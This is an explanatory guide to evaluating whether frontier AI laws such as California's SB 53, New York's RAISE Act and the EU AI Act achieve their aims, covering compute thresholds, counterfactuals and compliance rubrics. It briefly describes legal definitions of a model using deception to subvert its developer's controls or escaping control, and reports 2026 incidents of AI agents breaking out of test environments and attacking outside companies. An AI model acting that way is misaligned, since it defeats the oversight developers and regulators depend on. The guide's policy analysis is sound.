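# How to evaluate whether mandatory AI compute-reporting and safety rules achieve their stated outcomes

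## The rules and the basic ideas of evaluation

Since 2023, several governments have placed legal duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. Most of these laws require a company to document how it manages catastrophic risks, publish at least part of that document, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Whether a company is covered depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model. Evaluating such a rule means finding out whether it achieves its stated outcomes, which is harder than finding out whether companies obey it.

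### Training compute and why laws use it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model does better on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. People confuse it with FLOP/s, which chip makers use to measure speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of state and international AI rules by a Washington think tank, makes this mistake when it describes the legal threshold as operations per second.

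As a rule of thumb, the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

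Which operations count toward the threshold is a legal question as well as a technical one. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold, though neither stage crosses it alone.

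SB 53 gives no direct reason for choosing compute, but its instructions for revising the threshold come close. They favour a definition that is simple to use, that lets a developer know before training whether the law will apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two. A developer has to plan its chips and budget before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Compute does less well on outside verification, because outsiders can usually only estimate a figure that the developer keeps private.

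These rules rest on the assumption that more compute tends to mean more capability, and more capability more potential for harm. Compute is a reasonable first filter but an unreliable measure of danger. The California legislature acknowledged this in its findings, warning that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risk. Its stated aim was to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies, and it added a revenue threshold for the heavier duties. CSIS notes that the European Union sets lower thresholds than California and lets regulators designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk.

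### The main regimes

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that California's threshold matches the order's and exceeds the EU's 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its proposed rule for regular reporting.

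| Regime | Coverage | Main duties | Regulator and maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data); very large computing clusters | Report training activities, protection of model weights and results of safety tests to the federal government | Commerce Department; the order itself set no fine | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
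| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP or by designation | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Heavier tier: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
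| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | All: transparency report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework; send summaries of internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues; $1 million per violation | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
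| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems above 10^26 FLOP that also meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents; report results to the ministry | Ministry of Science and ICT; 30 million won, with a grace period of at least a year | In force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Close to California's, plus registration; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General seeks penalties of $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force January 2027 |
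| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of large advanced models (exact threshold not confirmed) | Similar to California's, plus independent audits of compliance | Not confirmed | In force January 2027; audits from 2028 |

CSIS compared nine AI laws, bills and voluntary codes and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The maximum fines differ widely. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and South Korea's is about $20,000.

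SB 53 defines its subject narrowly, and this affects every later step of an evaluation. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. The definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, is also narrow. It covers tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control that results in the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model's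 use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 uses compute to decide who falls under the law, but its required disclosures do not include a compute figure. This makes it a safety-disclosure rule with a compute threshold, whereas Executive Order 14110 was a full compute-reporting rule. Evidence about one kind of rule does not necessarily apply to the other.

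### Amendments and the threat of federal pre-emption

Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the amendment added both the compute test and the revenue test. Commentary on RAISE from 2025 therefore describes a substantially different version of the act.

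New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The 72-hour clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no such express limit. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor with independent, state-licensed audits and possible limits on computing resources.

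California's stronger rules were still drafts at the start of December 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies in September to recommend changes, including a duty to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. That month he also signed two laws on AI auditors, one creating a framework for independent verification and the other a state registry. The agencies responded on 18 November with recommendations that included state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown authority and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI,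 Anthropic releases* adds that the changes would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills by 1 December, but the new Legislature did not take office until 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

Requirements for independent audits have been especially unstable. According to CSIS, drafts of both the California and New York laws required third-party evaluation, but both states dropped the requirement before the laws were signed. Illinois kept an audit requirement. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* describes it as a review of whether developers comply with their own policies, which is more limited than a test of whether the models are safe.

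Federal law could still override all three state laws. SB 53 includes a clause that makes it inapplicable wherever federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money. Reports differ on how much of this had happened by June 2026. Associated Press found no indication that the White House had sued over a state's AI law or withheld funds, while Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États américains* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had joined a suit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law. That law concerns high-risk uses of AI, so neither account describes the federal government suing over the three frontier-model laws.

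In Congress, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, while imposing federal safety plans and audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 1 December, however, Trahan was reworking a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only less stringent state laws, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of these proposals had become law.

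Evaluators have about one year to observe California's original law, SB 53, without the other two state laws also in force. It was the only one of the three in force during 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect in January 2027, and California legislators may rewrite SB 53 soon after.

### Output, behaviour, outcome

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit outside a school and installs a camera. The new signs and the fines are *outputs*, the things the rule directly produces. Whether drivers slow down is *behaviour*. The town wants fewer children to be hurt, so the number of injuries is the *outcome*. The rule can fail at either step. Drivers may keep speeding despite thousands of fines, or they may slow down without preventing injuries because the real danger was a blind corner.

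Suppose the street had 12 injuries in the year before the new limit and 7 in the year after. The council can't conclude from this that the limit prevented five injuries, because injuries may have fallen for other reasons, such as a dry winter or a new bypass. It needs to know how many injuries the street would have had in that second year with the old limit. This is the *counterfactual*, and nobody can observe it, because the street cannot both have and not have the new limit in the same year.

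One can still estimate it. Say a group of similar streets in the next town kept the old limit, and their injuries fell from 12 to 9. Those streets are a *comparison group*, cases outside the rule that show roughly what would have happened without it. If they are a good match, the school street would probably have had about 9 injuries without the new limit, so the limit accounts for about two of the five fewer injuries.

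The same mistake can also hide a law's effect. If traffic had grown and injuries on the comparison streets had risen from 12 to 15, a steady 12 outside the school would mean that the limit prevented three injuries, even though the council's figures showed no change. Comparing figures from before and after a law is therefore not enough to show whether the law had an effect.

Comparison groups can also be misleading. The council may have chosen the street because it had just had an unusually bad year, in which case some improvement was likely whatever the council did. Drivers avoiding the camera may turn into the next street and cause accidents there. If the evaluator uses that street for comparison, the limit will look more effective than it is.

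### The same ideas applied to AI rules

Safety frameworks on company websites and incident reports filed with California's Office of Emergency Services are outputs. Behaviour is what the developer does differently, such as running a test it would have skipped or holding back a model. The outcome is a lower risk of catastrophic harm, which is nearly impossible to observe over short periods. Even if a law halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the most likely observation in any one year would be no catastrophe, with or without the law. Evaluators therefore have to rely on behaviour and less severe incidents, and then argue about how closely these track the risk.

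The counterfactual is hard to establish even for the simplest output, a published safety framework. According to SB 53's own findings, in the text at AGORA, the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily. Brookings also notes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claimed to do, and that Anthropic said the requirements largely matched its existing practice. An evaluator who counted the frameworks online in early 2026 and credited them all to SB 53 would repeat the council's error. The legislature's complaint was that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so improved content would be better evidence of the law's effect. The law may also have an effect without any visible change, if it keeps companies from dropping a practice under competitive pressure.

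Other events in 2026 also make it hard to attribute a change to SB 53. Suppose a developer greatly strengthened the containment of its test environments that October. SB 53 had been in force for nine months, but the European Commission had gained its enforcement powers in August, and AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, as Jefferson Public Radio reported. Public alarm was high, and the governor was openly considering a special session on tougher rules. Any of these could explain the change, and some would have done so without SB 53, so an evaluator can't identify the cause from the date alone.

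There is also no obvious comparison group of companies unaffected by the rules. Brookings estimates that roughly five to eight companies fall under SB 53's heavier duties, and thinks they are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. Most of them also face the EU's rules. Developers below the compute threshold are one possible comparison group, but they build weaker models, and some may copy the leaders' frameworks because customers and investors expect it. Evaluation is still possible, but a simple before-and-after chart will show very little about whether the rules worked.

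### The evaluator's tasks

The work falls into a sequence, and the order matters because a mistake early on spoils what comes later.

1. State the claims. "Safer AI" is not testable. "Developers subject to the law report loss-of-control incidents sooner than they otherwise would" is, at least in principle.
2. Check compliance. This covers whether the required documents exist, whether they contain what the law demands and whether the company does what its framework promises. It also covers the threshold itself: whether developers count their compute correctly, and whether some change their training plans to stay below the line.
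3. Measure behaviour and outcomes, with particular care over incident counts, since a reporting law can raise the number of reports while the number of incidents stays flat or falls.
4. Estimate the counterfactual, using a comparison group if a credible one exists.
5. Trace the causes within individual cases where the firms are too few for statistics, for instance by finding out who inside a company decided to delay a release, and on what grounds.
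6. Bring in evidence from older rules in other industries, where evaluators have had decades of data and many more firms.
7. Build the evaluation into the next rule before it takes effect. Nobody can go back afterwards to collect the "before" figures, and for New York and Illinois the time to collect them runs out on 1 January 2027.

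## Turning a law's stated purpose into testable claims

An evaluator should start from the purposes that lawmakers wrote down, since testing a law against some other purpose would not show whether it achieved its stated ones. But lawmakers seldom write purposes with testing in mind. They list several at once, give no baseline or date, and use words like "ensure" for results that a reporting duty cannot guarantee.

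Evaluators can sort a law's aims into three kinds: informing government (and sometimes the public), changing what developers do, and reducing catastrophic harm. A law can achieve the first without the other two, and each needs different evidence. A filed report may show that officials were informed without showing that anyone is safer.

### The aims in three texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with sixteen findings. Most give background or set out general principles, such as the value of transparency and whistleblower protection. Four carry the main aims:

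- Finding (k) calls for legislation to track the frontier and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, without burdening smaller companies.
- Finding (l) calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", so that government and public have timely and accurate information.
- Finding (m) asks for prompt incident reports, so that government can monitor, assess and respond.
- Finding (p) gives the intent as more transparency, and adds that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

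These aims are mostly to provide information. The text of (p) states that safety depends on due care, but not that the law will produce it. The duties go further, since a large developer must comply with its own safety framework.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, makes bolder claims. It describes transparency as the means of ensuring safety, and incident reporting as a way to catch harms before they become catastrophes. An evaluator should test these claims too, but record that they come from a staff analysis, because falling short of them is a milder criticism of the law than failing to meet an aim in the statute.

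Executive Order 14110 had an ambitious purpose but imposed modest duties. Section 4.2(a) directed the Commerce Department to require reports "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure (Federal Register, 2023). The reports, which included the results of red-team tests (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave), could help officials verify that a model was safe. But they could not ensure it, because section 4.2(a) did not require developers to fix the problems the tests found. The stated purpose also includes availability, so even if the remaining models were safe, the rule would have failed by its own standard if it had driven a developer to stop supplying the government.

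The department's proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was plainer about its purpose. It placed the reporting duty among the bureau's existing rules for surveys of American industry. The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* summarises the aim as protecting national security by collecting data through quarterly reports. A fair test would have been whether, by a set date, the department held a complete and accurate list of covered training runs and clusters. Nobody can run that test now that the order has been revoked.

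The EU AI Act has the broadest purpose of the three. The European Commission's *Article 1* lists four aims: a better-functioning internal market, wider uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. These aims cover the whole act, most of which has nothing to do with frontier models, so an evaluator of the frontier-model duties has to infer narrower aims from the duties. For example, the duty to notify the Commission of a large model is meant to inform government, while the duty to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk is meant to change conduct.

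### When aims conflict

Suppose a testing duty delays European releases by two months and halves the number of models released with a serious flaw. The duty would have improved protection but may have hurt uptake and innovation. Article 1 does not rank these aims, so we can't tell from the text whether the duty is a success.

European legislators faced a version of this problem in 2026. In the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they acknowledged that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected for high-risk AI systems, a category separate from frontier models. They promised to reduce the burden without reducing protection. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act's purpose sentence stayed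 the same, while its clause on supporting innovation now also covers companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized.

An evaluator can test the claim "less burden, no less protection" only with a measure of protection from before the change. Companies can readily report what they save, but lost protection may not show for years, so an evaluator who measures only the savings will almost always find a success. It is better to report the results for each aim separately and state the size of any trade-off between them, because a single combined score would hide how the evaluator weighted the aims.

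SB 53 has a similar conflict between informing people and keeping dangerous details secret. The California Legislature let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests. Industry groups quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still worried that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries sent to the state. Evaluators therefore need to test separately whether the law informs the government and whether it informs the public.

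### Rewriting a finding as a claim

Finding (l) states that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that mandatory reporting is required. No observation could refute the second half as it stands. A testable version has to name who should change, what should change, compared with what, and by when. For example:

*By 1 January 2027, a reader can learn from every large developer's published documents which catastrophic risks it tested for, what it found and whether outsiders took part. In September 2025, a reader could do this for only some of them.*

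If one large developer still leaves those questions open in January, the claim is false.

Rewriting the finding also exposes a gap in the law, because legislators wanted "standardized" reporting but set no common tests or thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained that model cards, the documents developers publish with a new model, vary so much in depth that some models can falsely appear safer than others. Yet its analysis acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosure. All the reports could become more detailed and still be impossible to compare, so the amount of disclosure and its comparability need separate indicators.

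### SB 53's causal chain

SB 53 could lower risk in two ways. Developers could publish frameworks, follow them, make different decisions as a result, and so build or release less dangerous models. Developers could also send confidential reports to government officials, who would learn from them and act. Each step depends on an assumption, and late amendments to the bill weakened several of these assumptions.

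**Frameworks contain firm commitments.** The assumption is that developers who must publish a framework will make promises specific enough to break. The act lists ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. It could cover a topic by writing "We assess dangerous capabilities as appropriate," which commits it to almost nothing. An outsider could check whether a developer had broken a more specific promise, such as "We will not release a model that passes this test until this safeguard is in place."

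**Developers keep their commitments.** This claim assumes that developers fear a penalty or exposure. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version had a $10 million maximum, independent audits from 2030 and whistleblower protection for contractors. Legislators removed all three. The law also gives developers an incentive to promise less, because they can be punished for breaking a strict framework but face little legal risk for publishing a vague one. Evaluators can watch for weakened commitments because a developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

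**The commitments change decisions.** This assumes that the framework requires something the developer would not have done anyway, which is doubtful where the law codifies existing practice. Anthropic argues in its letter of support, reproduced in the committee's analysis, that the law would still matter because competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If Anthropic is right, a successful law will produce no visible change in what developers do. Evaluators should therefore check whether covered developers keep burdensome commitments when a rival is about to overtake them, as the argument predicts.

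**Different decisions lower the risk.** This holds only if the frameworks address the right dangers, the safeguards work, and much of the risk comes from companies that the law covers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations disputed the last condition, arguing that smaller firms can build risky models too and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller firms may be able to build such models in the future.

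Even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for this link. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is about 82 per cent. If the law halves the yearly chance, this rises to about 90 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe is therefore only about 10 per cent more likely if the law works than if it does nothing. Evaluators need a closer proxy, such as how long skilled testers take to get past a model's safeguards.

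**Reports reach the state.** This assumes that developers notice incidents and that the legal definition covers the ones that matter. Late amendments limited some categories to events that cause actual harm. An empty register could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, or that the incidents fell outside the definition. Developers file through a confidential portal, described on the California Office of Emergency Services web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the office's annual summary.

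**Officials act on the reports.** This requires a reader with enough expertise and authority. The office must review developers' incident reports and may forward them to the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order a developer to change or withdraw a model, so another body would have to do that.

| Link | Indicator | Data source | When change should show | Result that counts as failure |
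|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks contain firm commitments | Number of breakable commitments on each of the ten topics | Developers' websites; archived versions from before September 2025 | 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect | Most large developers commit to no more than they did voluntarily |
| Developers keep their commitments | Share of commitments with evidence of fulfilment; number weakened or dropped | Transparency reports; justifications for changes; Attorney General's annual report on employee disclosures | At each release; annual reports begin in January 2027 | A developer skips a promised assessment without consequence, or developers weaken more commitments than they strengthen |
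| Commitments change decisions | Releases delayed, restricted or given extra safeguards because of a framework | Interviews; company records; internal-use summaries, if the state grants access | End of 2027 | Nobody can document a decision that would have gone differently |
| Different decisions lower the risk | Time and skill needed to defeat safeguards, at similar levels of capability | Independent testers | End of 2028 | Safeguards are no harder to defeat than in 2025 |
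| Reports reach the state | Share of known qualifying incidents reported within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services records and annual report; press and researchers' incident lists | Annual reports begin in January 2027 | A known qualifying incident goes unreported, or grave incidents keep falling outside the definition |
| Officials act on them | Warnings, investigations or legal changes that draw on the reports | Legislative records; Department of Technology's yearly advice on the law's definitions; interviews | End of 2027 | No official can name a decision that the reports changed |

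The act sets the start dates for the annual reports. The other deadlines are judgements about how long each change should take. An evaluator could defend different deadlines, provided they set them before seeing the data.

Evaluators can easily be too confident in a chain like this because each step sounds reasonable. If each of the four steps on the developers' route had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the one before it held, the whole route would have only a 41 per cent chance.

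Testing the links separately also shows legislators what to fix. If the frameworks stay vague, the Legislature could set minimum content for them. If developers write specific frameworks and follow them but no decisions change, tougher enforcement would not help much, because the frameworks require too little.

### The evidence dilemma

Some of SB 53's supporters would give some of these links more weight than others. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this account, SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by generating evidence about AI risks for later policy.

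The law's history supports this reading. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended "evidence-generating policy", or rules that produce the information later rules will need. SB 53 adopted several of its recommendations. Some of the people who worked on the California report also worked on the Carnegie report, so they were partly describing an approach they had helped design.

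If SB 53's main aim is to produce evidence, it could succeed even if it never changed a developer's decision. If evaluators found that the frameworks were vague and companies ignored them, legislators would learn that disclosure is not enough and could write a stronger law with more confidence. This standard also suits a new law, because it can produce useful evidence within a year or two, while a measurable fall in risk would probably take longer.

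One objection is that information achieves little if nobody acts on it. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether anyone does. Suppose legislators are considering mandatory independent testing, which would cost 10 units. Testing would prevent a loss of 40 if developers' safeguards have a serious gap. Legislators put the chance of a gap at 20 per cent, so the expected benefit of testing is 8, less than its cost. They decide against testing and accept an expected loss of 8.

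Suppose SB 53's reports would reveal for certain whether the gap exists. Legislators could then require testing only when it was needed, and their expected cost would fall to 2 (20 per cent of 10), making the reports worth 6 units. If legislators acted on a reported gap only half the time, the expected cost would be 5 and the reports would be worth 3. If they never acted, whether because of lobbying or federal law, even accurate reports would be worth nothing.

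Even the evidence standard requires reports to be accurate, not just published and filed. SB 53 looks weakest on accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, but the final law requires no audit. Ziosi also argues that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

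California's agencies recommended much tougher rules in November 2026, which could be an early sign that the approach works. But AI agents had publicly broken out of test environments that year, and officials could have read about it in the news. To credit SB 53, an evaluator would need to show that the agencies learned something new from its reports and that this affected their recommendations.

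The evidence standard also needs a failure criterion. Before the first annual incident report appears, an evaluator could list the questions a legislator would need answered to choose the next rule, such as how many incidents involved models used only inside a company, how long developers took to discover them, and whether existing safeguards stopped any. The evaluator can then count how many of these questions can be answered from the report. The number may be small, because the office must anonymise and aggregate its data, and with perhaps five to eight large developers there is little data to aggregate. If most of the questions remain open, SB 53 will have fallen short on the aim its supporters consider most important.

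It would be fair to expect useful evidence in early 2027 and decisions based on it by the end of that year. Supporters who want to judge the law mainly by the evidence it produces should commit to that standard before the results arrive. If they adopt it only after the frameworks are found to have changed nothing, nobody will be able to tell whether producing evidence was the original aim or an excuse made afterward.

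## Checking whether developers comply

A company can publish every document that a law requires and still break the promises in them. An evaluator therefore needs to ask four questions about compliance:

1. Did the developer file the document?
2. Does the document contain what the law demands?
3. Is it true?
4. Does the developer follow it?

The questions get harder as the list goes on, because more of the evidence sits inside the company. Someone who finds a safety framework on every large developer's website has answered only the first question, although it would be easy to announce the result as full compliance. Under SB 53, the evidence divides roughly like this:

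| Question | What an outsider can check | What the state can see, through filings or an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer file it? | Frameworks and transparency reports on company websites, with archived copies to show dates | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments |
| Does it contain what the law demands? | The public text, compared with the law's list of topics | The text without redactions |
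| Is it true? | Independent tests of the released model; contradictions between documents; public accounts by employees | Test logs, training records, confidential whistleblower reports |
| Does the developer follow it? | Published promises, compared with what the developer reports at each release | Minutes, emails and security records |

Outsiders can check public filings, but not confidential ones, by saving dated copies and comparing them with the dates of model releases. The rule quoted on Cal OES's reporting page lets a large developer replace the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries with another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. Outsiders don't see that notice, so they can't tell whether a summary is late. The office's portal also accepts reports from the public, which gives officials one way to notice that a developer has not reported.

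Checking whether developers' statements are true is harder. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer can therefore publish a false claim without breaking the law, so an evaluator should record whether a claim is accurate separately from whether it is legal.

An outsider checking a safety test result would want to repeat the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how open AI companies are, found that companies seldom publish enough detail for that. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model has an ability or has just seen the answers. Compute figures need separate checks, which rely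 on hardware and energy.

The hardest thing to check is whether a developer follows its framework, partly because many promises are conditional. A typical promise is "if a model reaches this level of capability, we will apply this safeguard before release." An evaluator has to check whether the model reached that level and whether the developer applied the safeguard. The developer usually runs the capability test, so it controls the evidence on both points.

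People who have studied SB 53 disagree about how well anyone can check whether developers comply with it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a law under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both descriptions can be right, because the state can investigate a developer but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to inspect one that has aroused no suspicion.

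### Scoring the documents

To check a document's content, an evaluator turns the law into a rubric, a list of questions that a reader can answer from the text. The evaluator should write the rubric before reading the new documents. Otherwise, they may drift towards criteria that the documents happen to meet, or that an unpopular company happens to miss. They can test the rubric on older frameworks first.

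Evaluators can use the ten topics that SB 53 lists for a framework as the headings of a rubric, but each topic needs two scores. One should show whether the framework covers the topic as the law requires, and the other whether it makes a commitment specific enough that evaluators could tell if the company broke it. A vague paragraph can satisfy the law without committing the company to anything, so evaluators who combine the scores may blame a company for a weakness in the law.

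Wan and colleagues give each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough answer. Such examples are worth including in other rubrics because they help settle many borderline cases. For the security of model weights, an evaluator might accept "we log every access to the weights and review the log weekly" as a promise that could be broken, and reject "we follow industry best practice."

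Two people should then score every document independently. The evaluator should publish how often they agreed before discussing their differences, because agreement afterward mostly results from the discussion.

A simple percentage can make this agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders each answer 100 yes-or-no items, each say yes to 80 of them, and give the same answer on 84. That sounds good. But if both had handed out their 80 yeses at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 items (64 where both said yes and 4 where both said no). A common measure called Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance:

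kappa = (84 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.5

The coders' agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect, which suggests that some of the items are ambiguous. Kappa, which measures this agreement, is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same, as they may be for a legal requirement that all developers easily meet, so it is best to publish the raw counts as well.

Evaluators should score redacted passages as a separate category, because counting them as missing would penalise a developer for something legal, and counting them as present would give credit for text the evaluator cannot read. Suppose a framework meets 24 of a rubric's 40 items, fails 10 and redacts 6. Its score is 60 per cent if the redacted items all fail and 75 per cent if they all pass. An evaluator should report that range along with the three counts.

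Leaving redacted items out of the calculation would encourage secrecy. The framework above would score 24 out of 34, or 71 per cent. If the developer then redacted five of the ten passages that had failed, its score would rise to 24 out of 29, or 83 per cent, even though it had told the public less. Evaluators can also score the explanations for redactions, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits.

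A report can cover every required item and still contain no new information. Brookings asks whether transparency reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate. A simple check is to compare a developer's successive reports and measure how much of the risk discussion was copied from the previous model's report. Some repetition is reasonable because methods carry over, but identical text about two models with very different abilities would be a bad sign.

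### What existing scorecards measure

Two public scorecards grade AI companies, but the grades don't directly measure compliance. Their creators designed them for other purposes, and their criteria overlap only partly with the law's requirements.

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 cover the model itself, including tests for risk; and 36 cover its use and effects after release. The team asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information itself for six of them. It used AI agents to help search but reviewed every item by hand because the agents could not replace human searching.

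The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The team took this as a sign that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into the scoring process.

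The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell in 2025, partly because the method changed. In 2024 the team began to accept reports from the companies, which disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 it revised the indicators for the first time, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cautions readers to keep that in mind when comparing the scores. The team also scored some companies for the first time that year. But some of the decline in openness was real. The developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

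Few of the 100 indicators correspond to a duty under SB 53. Some cover risk thresholds, outside testing and protection against model theft, as the law does, but a company can gain or lose just as many points on its water use, the pay of its data workers or the cost of its model. The EU AI Act covers more of the indicators, but it requires developers to give much of the information to regulators rather than the public. A company that documented its training compute for the European Commission but didn't publish it could obey the law and still score zero on that indicator. The index is more useful as a baseline. Its 2025 edition appeared in December, just before SB 53 took effect, so an evaluator could score the same companies again on the indicators that match its requirements.

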